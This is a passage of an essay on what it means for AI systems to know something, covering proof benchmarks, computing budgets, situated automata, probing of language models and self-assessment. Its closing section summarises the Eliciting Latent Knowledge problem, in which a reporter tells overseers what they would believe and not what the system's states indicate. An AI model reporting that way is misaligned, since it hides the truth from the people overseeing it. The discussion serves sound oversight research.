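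Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested something close to this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or restore their missing parts. Most of the proofs use a notation for propositional logic that is simple and short enough to explain in a prompt. The problems are abstract, so remembered facts help little. A program checks every proof, ignoring small slips in notation, and finds the first real error.

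They evaluated 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On one task, writing proofs in simple propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35 per cent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 per cent. On a harder proof-writing task, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini 6 per cent. These five models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest systems of autumn 2026. No model in the study solved the hardest tasks.

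Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared the steps in a model's proofs with its judgments of the same steps in isolation. Suppose a model writes a proof that infers p from q and "p implies q". This is a mistake, since q could be true for some other reason. But when the researchers ask the model separately whether p follows from those two premises, it correctly answers no. They found that models often contradict themselves in this way, and devised an Epistemic Stability Index to measure how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgments. Even leading models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well.

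A defender of closure can describe such a model as having contradictory commitments, in effect both that the step is valid and that it isn't. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't help us predict which mistakes the model will make, and applying closure to the contradiction would imply that the model "knows" everything.

If what a model knows depends on its computing budget, we can treat writing the proof and judging the step as separate tasks. The model knows that the step is invalid when it can devote all its effort to that question, but may not know it when it has a whole proof to write. This explanation needs testing, because the model might be reacting to the context rather than lacking computation. Researchers could give the model more tokens and tell it to recheck every line of its own proof. If it then removed the invalid steps, too little computation would be a good explanation.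 If it still approved them in its own proof but rejected them in isolation, a larger budget would not solve the problem.

### Where the system ends

Applying a work budget to a system requires deciding what the system includes. Language models often run inside a controlling program that writes prompts, tests the answers and tries again. Sunehag points out that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean its weights alone and sometimes this whole arrangement. A prompt from the controlling program counts as outside help if the system is the model alone, but as part of the system's own work if the system includes the program.

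The choice can change a result greatly. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with a plain harness, the program that connects it to the test, and 95 per cent with a harness that also saves the model's notes and returns them to it later. Both scores are correct, but each measures the model's weights together with a harness, not the weights alone. The first is more useful for comparing the model with others on the same plain harness, and the second for predicting what a customer who uses the note-saving harness can achieve.

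OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a real and more extreme case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 agents working at the same time reached the solution after 88 hours. Sunehag adds that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century.

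Closure implies that anyone who accepts the axioms of mathematics has always known this theorem, if it is correct. If we specify a budget, we can say that the group of agents knew how to prove it within 88 hours. The announcement gives no evidence that one agent could have done so in an hour. The figures are only an upper limit on the work needed, because much of the group's effort may have gone into dead ends. Now that the proof is public, a model with the paper in its prompt could copy it, which is why Sunehag's definition limits the input.

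### Has anyone verified the proof?

The answer is partly yes. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and Mint reports that producing and checking it took another 17 hours. The theorem covers versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that these are two of the four alternatives in the Clay Institute's statement, and that nobody had published a refereed independent verification by 12 September.

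Ten days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof isn't a faithful translation of the written one. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it delivers. The corresponding Lean estimate is weaker because it requires five more, and the Lean program reaches it by a different calculation.

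Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, written for the Hindustan Times after a meeting of mathematicians on 29 October, reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, but it can't replace a review of the written proof.

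Whether the theorem is true is also a separate question from what mathematicians have learned from it. Sunehag would credit them with more knowledge if the proof gave them methods that reduce their work on related problems. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that so far "the paper doesn't teach us much". Others have begun to learn something from it. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the argument in a more accessible form and added a simpler model of the flow's inner core, but they claim no original mathematics.

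The boundary matters for a single person too. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that the proof is computer code that Alpöge does not yet fully understand. If the code is correct, Alpöge and his computer can together justify every step, though he cannot do so alone.

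### Commitments and predictions

The best argument for closure is that it describes what a system is committed to. If a company promises two things that together imply a third, a customer can hold it to the third even if nobody at the company noticed the implication. If the third turns out to be false, at least one of the first two was false. Two inspectors should also agree about what a robot's rules require, even if one has a faster computer.

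This use of closure doesn't require anyone to have drawn the conclusions, or even to be able to. Its main weakness is that contradictory promises imply every conclusion, and no court would hold a company to all of them. Once an inspector finds a contradiction in the rules, the sensible response is to change them rather than apply closure to them.

The best argument for budgets is that they predict performance. The five-attempt model and the 22-attempt model may have the same information, but a user who can make only ten attempts should choose the first. Budgets also help explain discovery. Arkoudas and Batzoglou observe that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of set theory, yet mathematicians only suspected it was true until Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995. Under closure, we can't distinguish what they knew before the proof from what they knew afterwards.

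But on this view, "the system knows" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the budget, the extra input, the reliability and the system's boundary. A company could choose these after a test to make its product look good, so evaluators should publish them beforehand. Even then, the system may use its budget badly. In the TRIAGE experiments, models often allowed too few tokens for problems they had already solved.

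A simple way to choose between the two is to ask whether a faster computer would change the answer to the question one cares about:

| Question | Would a faster computer change the answer? | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Do the robot's delivery rules contradict each other? | No | Closure |
| Will the robot find a route before its deadline? | Yes | The time until the deadline |
| Does a public number determine its prime factors? | No | Closure |
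| Can an eavesdropper find those factors this year? | Yes | The computing power of the strongest likely eavesdropper |

Researchers can determine how much the budget matters for predictions by giving the system a sample of typical tasks at every budget its users might choose. If it solves 90 per cent of them at each budget, users can leave the budget out of their forecasts. If it solves 40 per cent at the smallest budget and 90 per cent at the largest, forecasts that leave it out will often be wrong.

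To answer some questions, we need both notions. Suppose a hospital's records imply that two drugs are dangerous together for a particular patient, but nobody draws the conclusion. We can use closure to identify the warning implied by the records. Whether the hospital is to blame also depends on how much work it would have taken to find the warning and how much work patients can reasonably expect a hospital to do.

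## What justifies ascribing knowledge to a system that stores no sentences?

The warning about the two drugs followed from written records, so it was at least clear which statements to reason from. A trained network contains no such records, and neither does a simple robot whose sensors connect almost directly to its wheels. We might base a claim that such a system knows something on how it behaves, on what we find inside it, or on how its internal states depend on its surroundings.

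Newell and Dennett both relied on behaviour. Newell ascribed to an agent whatever knowledge made its actions rational, and Dennett took a similar approach with his intentional stance. Researchers who use probes look at internal states instead. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling of SRI International based a theory on the link between those states and the world. These grounds can conflict, since a language model may hold information that never appears in its answers, and a robot may act sensibly with almost no internal state.

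### A robot with one bit of memory

Most theories of the time counted a machine as knowing a fact only if it stored a sentence expressing it or could derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, called this a very limited conception of knowledge and contrasted it with his "situated automata" approach. An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and a situated automaton does so in a particular environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge as a correlation between the machine's state and its environment. A machine in a given state knows φ if φ is true in every situation that can occur while the machine is in that state.

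Imagine that the delivery robot is waiting beside the goods lift. It has two sensors, one that detects whether the lift has power and one that detects whether the lift door is open. A circuit combines their outputs into a single bit, which is 1 when both sensors are on and 0 otherwise. The robot stores only this bit and drives into the lift when it is 1.

| Situation | Power | Door | Robot's bit |
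|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Open | 1 |
| B | On | Shut | 0 |
| C | Off | Open | 0 |
| D | Off | Shut | 0 |

When the bit is 1, only situation A is possible, so the robot knows that the power is on and the door is open. When the bit is 0, that single bit is enough for the robot to know that the power is off or the door is shut, but not which.

What the robot knows also depends on the building. If the door always shuts when the power fails, situation C can't occur. The door is then shut in every remaining situation where the bit is 0, so the robot knows that the door is shut. If a caretaker starts wedging the door open during power cuts, the robot loses this knowledge, although nothing inside it has changed.

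Like knowledge in the possible-worlds model, this knowledge is deductively closed, because anything that follows from statements true in every compatible situation is also true in all of them. But here the robot's wiring and surroundings determine which situations are compatible. Rosenschein and Kaelbling pointed out that a machine can satisfy all the laws of S5, the standard logic of knowledge, without storing any formulas. One of these laws is negative introspection. When the bit is 0, the robot doesn't know that the power is off. This is true in every situation compatible with that bit, so the robot knows that it doesn't know. The person describing the robot makes these inferences, not the robot itself.

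A designer can do the hard logical reasoning before the agent needs an answer, as in knowledge compilation. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a survey page at Oxford, describes how the designer specifies an agent in logical terms and then compiles the specification into a digital machine that contains no symbolic expressions and runs within a provable time limit.

The definition gives the robot some knowledge that it can't use. For instance, it knows the prime factors of every number, because they are the same in every situation. Pucella therefore classes situated automata as an account of implicit knowledge.

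The definition also allows no errors. If the door sensor sticks once in a million times, the bit can be 1 while the door is shut, so the robot never knows that the door is open. We could require φ to be true only 95 per cent of the time that the machine is in its state, but closure would then fail. If φ and ψ are independent and each is true 95 per cent of the time, both are true only about 90 per cent of the time, so the robot would know each of them without knowing "φ and ψ".

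### Brooks's robots and Clancey's observer

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that a robot can use the world as its own model. It doesn't need to update an internal map, because it can look again. His robots ran several layers of control at once. One kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third steered it towards distant places. No part of the robot stored an overall model of its surroundings.

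One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from the laboratory's offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand had closed. The arm received no message that the robot had found a can, so it also pulled back when a person put a can in the hand.

Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do a job in an untidy building without a stored description of the building, but not that the robot knows nothing. As long as the sensor works, an interrupted beam means that something is between the fingers, so by Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition Herbert then knows that something is there. Brooks's argument counts against stored models, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling's theory doesn't require.

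Brooks's approach is also less convincing for tasks that depend on things out of sight, as the philosopher David Kirsh objected in 1991. A delivery robot that found a room locked this morning can't see that from the corridor it is in now, so it needs some internal state that keeps track of the room. Brooks could decline to call that state a representation, but the dispute would then be mainly about the word.

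William Clancey, who had worked on medical expert systems at Stanford, criticized Newell in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989). He argued that a knowledge-level description is an observer's model of how a system interacts with its surroundings, and that it is a mistake to look for the knowledge inside the system. For example, a robot that simply keeps a wall on its left might always reach the post room by the shortest route in one building. An observer may say that the robot knows the shortest route, but in another building it might go round in circles.

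The lift example supports Clancey in one respect. Suppose the caretaker could wedge the door open during a power cut but never has. Someone has to decide whether situation C counts as possible, because the robot's circuit doesn't determine this. But two observers who agree on which situations are possible must also agree on what the robot knows, because the wiring and the building determine the rest. What the robot knows depends on that choice in the way speed depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure speed. Clancey's warning is more serious for language models, because their internal states are so complicated that a researcher who expects to find a certain fact has a good chance of finding something that resembles it.

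### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models contain facts that they don't express. For each question, they took a set of possible answers, paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and measured knowledge as the proportion of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

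The researchers compared external scores, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, with an internal score from a probe. Two of the external scores measured how likely the model was to generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third measured how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe on separate questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

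They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
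| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks three of them correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. By this measure the model has perfect internal knowledge of the fact, although it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

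Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The internal score exceeded every external score for every model and question type. The gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. On 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in 9 per cent of all questions.

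These figures are strong evidence that the models' internal states carry information that their ordinary answers leave out. It is less clear whether that information should be called knowledge. The probe gave even the best answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of only 0.465, which means more likely wrong than right. A random ordering of the six answers would put both correct ones on top one time in 15, so some of the perfect rankings could be luck, especially for questions with few rival answers. The researchers also had to supply the correct answer before the probe could pick it out, which is closer to recognising a name on a list than to recalling it.

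The practical gain was also modest. When the researchers chose the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

### Why a probe can find information that nothing uses

Suppose the delivery robot's battery voltage rises slightly in warm weather. An engineer could train a probe to read the building's temperature from the voltage, and the probe might be very accurate. But the robot doesn't use this information, so the correlation makes no difference to what it does. A language model has thousands of internal activations at every layer, and a classifier trained on them can pick up many correlations like this.

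The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides theories of what an internal state represents into those based on correlation and those based on use. On the first kind, a state represents cats if it occurs when cats are present; on the second, if it leads the system to behave in ways directed at cats. Correlation seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open, so many philosophers combine the two. The situated-automata approach relies on correlation alone, which is why the one-bit robot counts as knowing prime factors.

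Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to be right, the state should usually distinguish true statements from false ones.
- **Coherence.** It should treat a statement and its denial as opposites, give the same verdict on different wordings, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
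- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it in working out what to write.

A probe can easily meet an accuracy requirement for the wrong reason. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model treated a statement as true, and the probes were over 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

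Coherence alone doesn't justify ascribing knowledge to a model. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its denial get opposite values, without using labels for which statements were true. But a direction that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is true in a certain novel, can also give the two opposite values. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could change when the sentences contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence that the models have no single representation of truth.

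Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, so a probe that meets all four conditions may still be unreliable on disputed ones, where people would most like to know what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have nothing that meets all four, in which case they think it would not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

### Changing a state to see what follows

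Researchers test whether a model uses the information carried by its state by altering that state and watching what the model does. If the engineer could set the robot's voltage reading to what it would be on a warm day, the robot's deliveries would not change, and we could conclude that it does not use the temperature.

The clearest example, described by Chalmers, is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could read from the network's activations which squares held black or white pieces. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would read a black piece as white, and the network's next moves suited the altered board better than the real one. If the activations had merely correlated with the board, altering them would not have had this effect.

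Causal tracing finds which states matter before interpreting them. Researchers give a model the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it responds "Paris". They scramble the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer gives that answer, then restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring a middle layer brings "Paris" back, that layer helps supply the fact. Chalmers notes that the method handles only one chosen fact at a time.

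It is harder to test whether a model represents a statement as true than whether it represents the position of a game piece. Marks and Tegmark changed the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true and checked whether the model then called it false. This is useful evidence, but the model might use those activations only when asked whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test. If we make "umbrellas help keep people dry" register as false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. They also point out that nobody understands a model's overall method well enough to predict what every false belief would make it do. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would write different things.

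An intervention can also mislead, because a large enough change may push the network into a condition that never normally occurs, where almost any output could follow. Researchers should therefore make random changes of the same size as a control. The claim that the model uses a state is well supported only if the chosen change has the predicted effect and the random ones don't.

### Is it a belief or a goal?

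Even if a model uses a state, we may not know what attitude the model has to the state's content. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and it might be treating either one as a goal, a belief, or a supposition for the sake of argument. He calls the attempt to find this out "propositional interpretability", where a proposition is what a whole sentence expresses.

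Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Closure would make a complete log infinite, so he suggests recording only the active judgments, or letting the user search for particular ones.

Existing methods produce only fragments of such a log. Probes usually have to be trained for one proposition at a time. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by combining simpler probes. One finds people's names in the model's activations, another finds countries, and a third matches names to countries, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works for small invented worlds with a few kinds of fact. Chalmers expects the whole programme to take decades, and he concedes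 that nobody has a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content.

He also proposes to avoid the question of whether machines have minds by speaking of generalised attitudes. A thermostat could then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, without having beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This is a sensible way to let research proceed, but it makes attitudes very easy to ascribe. We still need something like Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to judge when an ascription explains more than a description of the wiring would.

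### Concepts that models apply but cannot explain

People often know how to do something without being able to state a rule for it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked for this gap in language models. They gave one model a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and had it label texts as fitting the concept or not. They gave a second model only the labelled texts and had it write a rule that would produce the same labels. They then applied both the original instruction and the new rule to fresh texts and measured how closely the two sets of labels matched.

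They did this for 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, peer review and news, using 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters. As a benchmark they included simple rules that a program can check, such as "the text contains a question mark". They then fitted a curve for each concept to see how transmission improved with more capable models:

| Trend | Concepts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
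| Already matches the simple rules | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up followed by a punchline |
| Still improving | 884 | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off below the simple rules | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a comedian's voice |

The 65 concepts stayed below the benchmark even with GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the other 14 models. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of these concepts, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76 per cent of those, so the concepts are not all vague.

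If the models had unspoken knowledge of these concepts, examples might convey what a rule could not. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 449 concepts by adding four labelled examples to the first model's instructions. In the two models where this helped, the average gain was about 0.006 bits, but differences of up to about 0.05 bits can arise by chance. Only four concepts improved by more than that in both models, about as many as expected by chance. They conclude that the models may not have this knowledge.

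That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The models labelled the 65 concepts as consistently as the others, so they were applying some stable standard, even if they could not pass it on. The experiment can't show whether that standard was right, because two models can score well by agreeing on a wrong rule. The classification of individual concepts is uncertain too. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60 per cent chance of ending up in the same group.

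### How well models judge their own knowledge

It would be simpler to ask a model what it knows. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on a range of such abilities. One test asked for an answer and a confidence percentage. A model that claims 90 per cent confidence on 100 questions and gets 60 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Another test asked the model to answer a question and then say whether it knew how to solve it. The model scored a point if it was right and said yes, or wrong and said no.

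The best model scored slightly higher than the average person on the whole benchmark, which also covers social and practical understanding. But most models did much worse than people at judging their own thinking and knowledge. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the strongest systems of autumn 2026 may do better.

High scores on the yes-or-no test are hard to interpret. On very difficult questions, a model that gets 5 per cent right and always says "no" scores 95 per cent, even if it has no ability to tell which questions it can answer.

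A model's words may also reveal less about its ignorance than its probabilities do. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested small, older models on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer. The models' stated confidence identified 16 to 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions, while entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, identified 57 to 78 per cent. Entropy did worse on the answerable questions, scoring 61 to 80 per cent against 96 to 99 per cent for stated confidence, but it was better on average in all three sets.

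A model's stated confidence can rise as its accuracy falls. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems together with misleading explanations. Its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 per cent, while its average stated confidence rose from 74 to 93 per cent. GPT-4o, a later model, became slightly less confident in the same test. Self-reports are useful evidence about what a model knows, but these results give no reason to let them override other kinds of evidence.

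### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case in which behaviour, self-reports and probes could all fail to reveal what a system knows. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the cameras. Because the system needs to model the vault to make its predictions, its internal states could reflect the theft, but the picture it predicts would look normal.

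The owners want a second program, a reporter, that reads those internal states and truthfully answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- One translates what the system's states indicate about the diamond.
- The other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and gives that as its answer.

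A reporter that states what the system knows and one that predicts what people would conclude give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, as they do in every correctly labeled training case. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, which is when the owners need the reporter. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed in a similar way, because their data could not separate truth from something that coincided with it.

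A natural remedy is to prefer the simpler or faster reporter. The Center's report objects that predicting a person's opinion might be easier than translating the states of a complex system, so this preference could select the wrong reporter. The report describes a possible failure in each of a series of such proposals. These failures don't prove the problem insoluble, since they are imagined cases and real networks may be easier to work with. But they show that a reporter's success on questions people can already answer is not enough to establish that it translates the system's states.

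### Evidence that would settle an ascription

Suppose someone claims that Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58. The probe's ranking is a start. The claim would be much stronger if the following also held:

- A probe trained only on other subjects still favours Volvo Buses, in new wordings, and rejects "Volvo Buses does not make the B58".
- Altering the state that the probe reads changes other answers that depend on the fact, such as whom to contact for the bus's spare parts, and random alterations of the same size do not.
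- A second model, trained on the same text with every mention of the B58 removed, shows neither effect.

The first test examines whether the state is linked to the world, and the second examines whether the model uses it. The third guards against crediting the model with something that the probe or the question supplied. Researchers should write down their predictions before running any of the tests, which would also answer the complaint that an observer can always find some ascription that fits. If the probe passed but the alterations had no effect, it would be more accurate to say that the model contains information about the B58 than that it knows who makes it.

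The vault needs a further test, using cases where the truth differs from what people believe. Researchers could build a simulated vault, show the people who label the training data only the camera images, and keep a separate record of where the diamond is. If the reporter identifies thefts that those people missed, it can't merely be repeating their opinion. But researchers can run this test only where they have such a record, and the owners of a real vault would need to trust the reporter where nobody has one.
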